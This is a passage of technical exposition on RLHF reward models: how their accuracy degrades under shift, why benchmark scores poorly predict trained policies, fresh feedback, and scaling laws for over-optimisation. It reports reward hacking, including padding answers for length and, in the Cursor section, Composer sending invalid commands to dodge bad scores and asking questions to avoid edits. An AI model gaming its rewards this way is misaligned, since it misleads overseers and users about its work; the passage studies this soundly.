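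After enough batches, the average answer reaches 300 words, and many answers are longer than any that people judged. The reward model still adds half a point per 100 words, because no comparison showed a length beyond which people stop preferring longer answers. It scores a 700-word answer two points above a 300-word answer of the same quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap predicts that 88% of people would choose the longer one. Readers might find it padded, but no reader takes part at this stage, so training continues to favor longer answers.

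*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also uses length as its example, and defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the tuned policy's answers. (This is separate from the finished model's gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.) Training favours answers that score unusually well, equally whether they are good or the reward model overrates them, so it can reinforce the reward model's mistakes without any deliberate search for them.

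Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for this effect at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the answers with both. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the reward model not used to train the policy giving the lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Because both halves came from the same pool of comparisons, the two reward models probably shared some errors, and the true loss of accuracy may have been larger than this test could show.

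The penalty for moving away from the starting model did little to prevent this. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 points per nat, and their policies typically moved less than 100 nats, so the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a point. In the example above, 400 words of padding would raise the reward by 2 points.

Their reward model could also fail badly on a single unfamiliar answer despite a high average score. On one test, it chose the better of two replies 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. But when the question was how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred the worse reply, a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The better reply admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies by hand, whereas the reward model had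 learned only from answers written by language models, which may explain the mistake.

### Accuracy with new judges, prompts and answers

The smallest departure from a reward model's training data is a new labeller. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons of four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of the choices made by new ones.

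Neither figure could have come near 100%, because the labellers often disagreed with one another. If each labeller matches a shared judgement 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, the reward models matched it about 83% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second, which makes them roughly as reliable as a single labeller. The small drop suggests that the choice of labellers matters little, but the prompts and answers came from the same sources throughout, so the comparison doesn't test either kind of shift.

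Lin and colleagues tested both kinds while comparing a separate reward model, which they call explicit, with the score that a DPO policy implies. They trained both versions on one of three sets of comparisons, then tested them on five other sets. They used three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

On familiar data, the explicit reward model and DPO's implied one were equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data both lost accuracy, but the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. DPO's implied score was 3% less accurate than the explicit model on average and 7% less accurate at worst. It also did worse when the researchers tested each shift separately, by moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, or by keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers. One possible reason is that DPO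 has to learn both to write good answers and to recognise them with the same probabilities, which may be harder than only learning to recognise them.

A difference of a few points in accuracy can matter when the scores are used for further training. The researchers had a 2-billion-parameter model write new answers, used one of the two scores to choose the better and worse ones, and trained the model on those choices. Ordinary DPO had already raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with DPO's implied score.

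These drops are modest because the new material required much the same judgments as the old. When the judgments differ, a reward model can do worse than chance. Bai and colleagues trained one only on comparisons of helpfulness and tested it on conversations in which people had tried to draw out harmful answers. Its accuracy fell significantly below chance, as did that of a reward model trained on harmlessness and tested on helpfulness. The helpfulness model had presumably learned to prefer answers that do what the user asks, which is the wrong preference when the user asks for something harmful. Training on a mixture of the two fixed most of the problem. Large reward models trained to judge both conversations and summaries did as well on each as specialised ones.

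### What benchmark scores predict

Developers use benchmarks to help them choose between reward models. These test whether a reward model picks the better answer on prompts where that answer is already known. One widely used benchmark is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% are real user requests that no earlier benchmark had published. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four, so random choice would score 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best one in the 2025 paper averaged 84.1%, with scores from 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% on checking exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

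Lin and colleagues ran their experiments only in English, so the modest drops they found may not hold in other languages. Those languages need their own tests, such as M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues built in 2024.

A good benchmark score is useful if the reward model will only choose between finished answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-n sampling). They did this with 113 reward models. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

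The scores predicted the results of training much less well. The researchers used PPO to train a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A very poor reward model gave poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, with test averages close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same comparisons. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies than these. Those reward models had started from a different family of language model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model rather than download the model itself.

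Results from 2026 are no more encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested benchmarks of individual users' tastes. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks and 0.37 for the paper's own. All three figures match multiples of 1/35, as they would if only six reward models were ranked, so they are very imprecise.

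Part of the explanation is that some mistakes matter far more than others. In the simplest version of the theory by Shang and colleagues, the push that training gives to an answer is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. A wrong score does little harm if the policy hardly ever gives that answer, or if the score is wrong but still below average, since training will discourage the answer anyway. An accuracy figure counts these mistakes in full.

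Some of a reward model's mistakes even help training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer deserves 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else deserves −1. The average score is then about −0.64, and training on the correct scores pushes the mediocre answer up about 176 times as hard as the best one. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy would go straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues devised measures of accuracy that ignore the mistakes least likely to do harm. These usually predicted training results better, but the correlations remained weak. The researchers used another reward model in place of people's true preferences throughout, so its errors also affect these figures.

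### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can also reach the same verdicts through different reasoning. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two reward models of a newer kind that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

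The reward model's written reasoning suggests that it can pick the right reply for the wrong reason. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and includes a few suggestions in a bulleted list, while the other coldly discusses the amygdala. The reward model correctly picks the first but justifies the choice by its bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points and leave out the sympathy.

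Lai and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, the reasons did not match in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 36.7% and 20.1%. Across all the reward models they used for training, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy, while the share of cases with both the right verdict and the right reasons had a correlation of at least 0.92.

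That second figure is probably too favorable to hold in general. It comes from a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained to give better reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and marked the answers, and a reward model's written reasons may not have determined its verdict. The two runs with equal accuracy and opposite outcomes are harder to explain by these limitations, and they show why a developer can't rely on accuracy alone.

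#### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

Writing out reasons before scoring seems to help somewhat. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reasons at length gave mismatched reasons for 34.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 44.8% for a version that doesn't, though their accuracy was almost identical. GPT-5 showed a similar improvement, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 24.9% without extended reasoning to 29.5% with it.

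Training a reward model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way and compared it with a version rewarded only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched the reference. They then used each version to train a policy that initially averaged 53.9 on eight tests.

| How Qwen3-14B was prepared as a reward model | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Share of those with mismatched reasons | Average score of the trained policy |
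|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Reward for correct verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Checking the reasons gave the best policy, by 2.3 points. But the version with the most mismatched reasons did slightly better than the one with no extra training, so the relationship is less consistent than the high correlation suggests. Nearly all of the policy's improvement was on tests of conversation and general instruction-following. Its scores in mathematics, science and code stayed about the same or fell slightly.

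An older idea is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, and to distrust answers on which they disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization", and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles help when one model overrates an odd answer by accident, because the others will probably score it lower. But if all the models learned from the same comparisons that longer answers win, they will all overrate padding, and there will be no disagreement to detect.

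More and cleaner data help with another part of the problem, wrong labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's public set of comparisons are wrong. Its theory suggests that a model can learn the right rule despite random errors, even when the share of wrong labels is not far below half. This requires enough comparisons, and good and bad answers that are easy to tell apart. The necessary gap between the share of wrong labels and half shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The data required rises steeply when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart.

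This result concerns new examples of the same kind as the old ones. More labels of that kind won't teach the reward model where the patterns it learned stop holding, but broader data might. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of comparisons, one better for safety and staying on topic and the other for factual accuracy. Training on both worked better than training on either alone for every base model they tried. Checking the data carefully also seems to help. The leading reward model on RewardBench 2 was an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers had people and AI systems check the preference data. It scored 84.1%, compared with 73.1% for Skywork's earlier reward model of the same size and from the same Llama family.

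Developers can also limit how long training relies on a reward they don't trust. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that puts RLHF last of eight training stages because its preference reward is the easiest to exploit. That stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on a test of difficult user requests, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains show that the RLHF stage was useful, but they don't show that it should come last, because the recipe didn't include a run with the stages in another order.

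### Fresh judgements

If the policy has moved away from the answers people judged, the direct remedy is to have people judge the new ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as effective but expensive and slow. Collecting new judgments in this way is also the kind of adaptability that Kaufmann and colleagues had in mind.

Bai and colleagues updated their reward model and policy about once a week for roughly five weeks. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model and policy, and gave that policy to the crowdworkers. They often used several versions at once, because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied and a single version would have produced a narrower set of comparisons. They collected 22,000 comparisons this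 way.

To find out whether the newer comparisons were better or merely more numerous, they trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. The second used about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 comparisons of answers that an early reward model had picked from a larger batch, and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

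This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of early ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updating, because a third of the new mixture came from selected answers rather than the weekly rounds. The researchers also suspected that their crowdworkers had improved during the project. The people who preferred the new policy came from the same workforce that had supplied the comparisons, so the result may not hold for other users.

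Even when trained on all the data, including fresh comparisons, the final reward model was less accurate on better answers. It predicted 74% of choices between the original model's answers, 70% between selected answers and 67% between answers from the weekly rounds. As the answers improve, the differences between them become harder to judge, so each round relies on less certain information. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta used a similar, roughly weekly routine for Llama 2 and kept 1.5 million older public comparisons in the mixture throughout.

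#### Practice without new judgements

Some of the benefit of updating needs no further human input. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of training a policy on the same set of comparisons. The offline method trained the policy directly on the recorded pairs. The online method first trained a preference model on those pairs, then generated new answers from the policy during training and used the preference model to choose between them. Both methods used the same loss function.

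On all four sets of comparisons, the online method reached a higher peak. It also generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Both methods eventually made the policy worse. Another model judged the answers in place of people, and the language models were not the strongest of their time.

The gap is surprising because both methods started with the same human information. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations and rejected most of them. Neither a wider range of answers nor better answers in the recorded pairs explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. The offline policies were better at telling good answers from bad ones, but they wrote worse answers. The offline method did improve when it used pairs written by a model close to the starting policy. A policy seems to learn most from corrections to the kind of answer it currently gives,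 even when a model makes the corrections.

That advantage can run out if the reward model never changes. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the first extra round with the explicit reward model added 3.5 points to the policy's win rate, and the second added only 0.3. The experiment tested only one small model, but one would expect this pattern once a policy has learned most of what it can from a fixed set of judgements.

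Choosing carefully which answers to show people could greatly reduce the number of fresh judgements needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a policy as each batch of choices came in. The reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, which the system used to pick informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched an offline method that used 200,000.

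The researchers, at Google DeepMind, expect a thousandfold saving at larger scale, with a million labels matching a billion, but this is an extrapolation from a measured tenfold saving at 20,000 labels. For the forecast to hold, the equivalent number of offline labels would have to rise 5,000-fold while the number of labels used rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million. The tenfold saving would already turn a ten-week labelling job into one week's work.

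### Products that learn from their users

A popular product can collect users' reactions without hiring anyone. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done more of this than most companies have described publicly. Its first system of this kind was Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, reports that training on users' reactions reduced the number of suggestions Tab showed by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. In that case, the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers concentrate, but it isn't evidence of better code.

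Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' interactions with the current model, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. Almost all of the training data therefore comes from the model in use or one very close to it, so response shift has little time to build up. The prompts come from real users, which also removes much of the prompt shift.

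In a comparison run on live users, the updated Composer 1.5 made edits that were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. The first two measures are also close to the reactions the training rewards, so they can't show whether the code was more correct.

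Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. It works by sending commands to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor then began counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

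Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and each exploit amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for failures users notice. But Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and users may not notice a hidden fault. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and the GPT-4o episode showed that people can approve of wrong or harmful answers. Training every five hours would spread such an error faster than training every few months.

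The approach adapts a model to its users as a group, and only after they have reacted. A customer with an unusual problem still gets the latest released version. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations and kinds of work, which would come closer to the adaptable systems Liu had in mind, but they report no results yet. They also expect feedback to become rarer as models take on tasks that last hours, though each reaction should be more informative because the user will be judging finished work.

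## How far optimisation can improve the model

Even if a reward model scored every answer correctly, training could improve the policy only so far. Some answers start out almost impossible under the policy, and the KL penalty discourages changes to its initial probabilities. Because of errors in the reward model, training past some point also makes the answers worse. Researchers have measured that point since 2022, and three theories from 2026 differ on how much improvement a limited amount of feedback can support.

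### The ideal policy

The ideal policy, as explained earlier, reweights the starting model's answers by their scores. For a single prompt, its formula is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor. To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to give the score, $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and put that into the training goal. The starting probabilities cancel:

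$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy now appears only in the last term, which penalises any difference from $\pi^*$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy can score higher than $\pi^*$ on this objective.

Consider a maths problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 tries. Suppose the correct solution scores $7\beta$ more than the wrong answers, which all score the same. Since $e^7$ is about 1,097, the solution's weight rises from 0.001 to 1.097, while the wrong answers keep their combined weight of 0.999. After rescaling, the solution has a probability of $1.097/(1.097+0.999)$, or about 52%. The KL divergence is

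$$0.523\ln\frac{0.523}{0.001} + 0.477\ln\frac{0.477}{0.999} \approx 2.9 \text{ nats}$$

A user who could almost never get the solution now gets it in about half of attempts. Rarer answers need a bigger lead in score, but the required lead grows slowly. A lead of $6.9\beta$ gives a one-in-a-thousand answer an even chance, and $13.8\beta$ does the same for a one-in-a-million answer. An answer whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero, because optimisation only multiplies the starting probability. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the score implied by a DPO policy is undefined for such an answer and unreliable for very rare ones.

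#### Where real training falls short of the ideal

Hardly any answer has a probability of exactly zero, but very unlikely answers can be almost as hard to reinforce in practice. The formula changes the weight of every possible answer at once, whereas real training scores only the answers that the policy writes. If the policy makes eight attempts at the maths problem, it finds the solution at least once in only 0.8% of cases. A solution with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never turn up, so the reward model could not score it. Training might still reach it indirectly, by first rewarding partial progress that makes the full solution more likely.

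The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real policy uses one network for all of them. An update that improves one answer changes others too, including answers to prompts that were not in the training set. The formula doesn't predict whether these changes will help or do harm.

Developers estimate the KL penalty from a sample of answers, and a few answers whose probability has changed enormously can make the estimate very noisy. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) study a common fix, capping each answer's contribution. An answer that has become 1,000 times likelier should contribute 6.9 nats, but under a cap of 5 nats it contributes 5, and its contribution stays at 5 if it becomes likelier still. A low cap reduces noise, but it also changes the goal of training, and more data can't undo that change. Tang, Chen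 and He therefore recommend raising the cap as the sample grows.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling improves answers without training the policy at all, which makes it a convenient way to study optimisation. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the starting model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If everything the model might write is ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, while the best of $n$ answers falls at rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ answers, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For 16 answers this is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.8 nats.

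The divergence given by the formula rises slowly, to about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit, although many papers treat it as exact. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it takes. The formula is accurate when the samples rarely include the same answer twice, which is normal for long text.

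In the maths problem, keeping the best of 740 attempts gives the correct solution about 52% of the time, the same rate as the ideal policy. Training the model to match that policy would therefore let it do as well in one attempt as it previously did in 740. If the best-of-740 method picks at random among equally scored wrong answers, its true divergence also equals the ideal policy's, at 2.9 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.6, almost twice as much.

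Beirami and colleagues also showed that, by the reward model's own scores, the answer chosen from $n$ beats a single ordinary answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 94% for 16 answers. If those scores are wrong, a 94% win rate may be a poor measure of quality.

### Why true quality peaks and then falls

Over-optimisation means training a model past the point where a higher reward-model score still indicates a better answer. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on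 the rest.

They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy score went on rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (The reinforcement learning curve is unreliable near the start, where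 its slope is infinite.)

With illustrative values of 1 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$, best-of-n would gain 0.75 at 1 nat, 1.0 at 4 nats, 0.75 at 9 nats and nothing at 16 nats. The peak, at 4 nats, corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

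A simple example explains the shape. Suppose 1 in 100 answers is good, with a true value of 2, and the reward model also scores it 2. Another 1 in 10,000 is bad, with a true value of −1, but the reward model scores it 4. All other answers have a true value of 0 and a score of 0.

| Answers to choose from | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
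| 100 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.19 | 1.71 |
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 4.00 | −1.00 |

Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 answers in 10,000 correctly and overrates the other one. It is very useful for choosing among up to 1,000 answers. With 10,000 to choose from, the overrated answer usually appears and gets the highest score. A test on a few thousand ordinary answers could easily miss this error, but strong optimisation selects for it.

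Milder errors only slow the improvement. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold reward then rises by half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy score, and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as very long ones.

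A flawed reward model doesn't have to produce this peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who described conditions under which quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

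#### What moves the peak

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Starting with a better model did not allow more optimisation before performance began to fall. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but the performance of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

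The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, but it did not improve the answers at any given distance from the starting model. It can prevent some of the damage, as can ending the training sooner. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance measured with one method does not apply to the other.

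Fresh feedback should move the peak further out. If developers split the training into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. Four rounds would add $1.39\,bd$, and another four only $0.69\,bd$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites this work for the conclusion that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains. But that conclusion has only been calculated, on the assumption that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. This assumption is probably too favourable, since the reward model in Anthropic's weekly updates became less accurate as the answers improved.

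The whole experiment also leaves out any errors in the human judgements that trained the gold model.

### Over-optimisation with newer models

The same rise and fall appears with models from 2025 and 2026. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where no automatic test can check the result. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which was better, and treated its verdicts as ground truth. They then trained smaller judges on its labels and used those judges' comparisons of newly written stories to train policies.

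One run used a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before each verdict to train a policy of the same size. The policy's Elo rating from the gold judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, which is used for chess players, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. At the same step, a policy trained with the judge as it was before its special training was rated 542, 41 points higher, even though that judge was weaker.

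Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. This complicates the earlier evidence that written reasons make a reward model more dependable. However, the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Making the judge larger helped even when it was already bigger than the policy.

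The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of new pairs of human stories. Nobody knows how well it would agree with people about the strange stories a policy writes late in training, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The fall in rating is therefore good evidence of over-optimisation against this judge, but weaker evidence that human readers would notice a decline.

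Continuous feedback doesn't always prevent a collapse. Asghari and colleagues, whose method updates the reward model after every batch of 64 choices, report that earlier methods of this kind suddenly got worse after some number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal for every answer. This changes how the policy learns but not the reward model, so flawed rewards were probably not the only cause. The choices in their experiments came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they still need to test the method with people.

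### A ceiling set by the amount of feedback

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the peak to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is suitable for any given prompt with probability $p$, which measures how far prompts overlap. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget (the largest divergence allowed), the average gain over the starting model is at most

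$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Training the model to favour good answers moves it away from its starting probabilities, and the budget $K$ limits how far it can move. For any positive number $t$, the gain in quality is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality. The smallest value of this bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With a budget of 4 nats, no amount of feedback can raise quality by more than about 2.8 standard deviations.

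The number of comparisons matters because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a new prompt. In the model, the developer knows nothing about answers outside these comparisons, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average. The policy can at best pick the best judged answer that fits the prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and here $N$ is at most about $2pM$.

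When the KL budget is ample, these are the ceilings:

| Comparisons | Overlap $p$ | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 5.2 standard deviations |
| 3 million | 1 | 5.6 standard deviations |
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 3.6 standard deviations |

Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 8%. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving in labels, but a saving that large can correspond to a modest difference in quality. Under the formula with full overlap, the ceiling for 200,000 comparisons is only about 10% higher than for 20,000. However, the theory does not cover their method, which chooses pairs based on earlier answers, because it assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about quality.

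Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the ceiling by comparing every pair in a set of answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the set could contain 774 answers. For large datasets, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling, even when the labels are noisy. The theory suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, since a smaller one wastes feedback and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For 300,000 comparisons, that is 12.6 nats with full overlap and 5.7 nats with an overlap of 0.001.

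#### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach, either by best-of-n or by reweighting the answers as in the ideal policy.

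A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gain in each of the ten settings, including four in which random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained at most about 80%. This is strong evidence that the returns to more comparisons diminish steeply.

It is weaker evidence for the square root. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. The two formulas also give similar forecasts. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add 30% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 under the square-root formula, and 37% under the plain logarithm. The researchers chose $a$ and $b$ to fit the data, so they tested the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling.

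The experiments went up to 8,192 answers, or about 8 nats from the starting model, and did not include training any policies. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than that, and people might label answers less consistently than the gold model did.

#### Whether judged answers inform unjudged ones

The ceiling depends on the assumption that a comparison provides no information about answers outside it, which the researchers' own experiment contradicts. The test prompts were all new, so the gold model had never compared any answers to them during training. The proxies still did much better than chance, so they must have learned patterns that carried over to new answers.

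An example shows how this could break the ceiling. Suppose an answer's quality is the number of desirable features it has, out of 20, and each feature is present half the time. An answer with all 20 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. A reward model could learn from 2,000 comparisons which features people like, and then recognise such an answer to a new prompt, even if nobody had judged a similar answer as a whole. With an overlap of 0.001, the formula would allow a gain of only 1.8 standard deviations.

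Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a simplified measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts. On that reading, the formula might still hold if each "answer" stood for a type of answer, such as one that gives an example before a definition. But then nobody can work out $p$ in advance, which makes the ceiling hard to use for planning. The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, from two to 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the value of more varied prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

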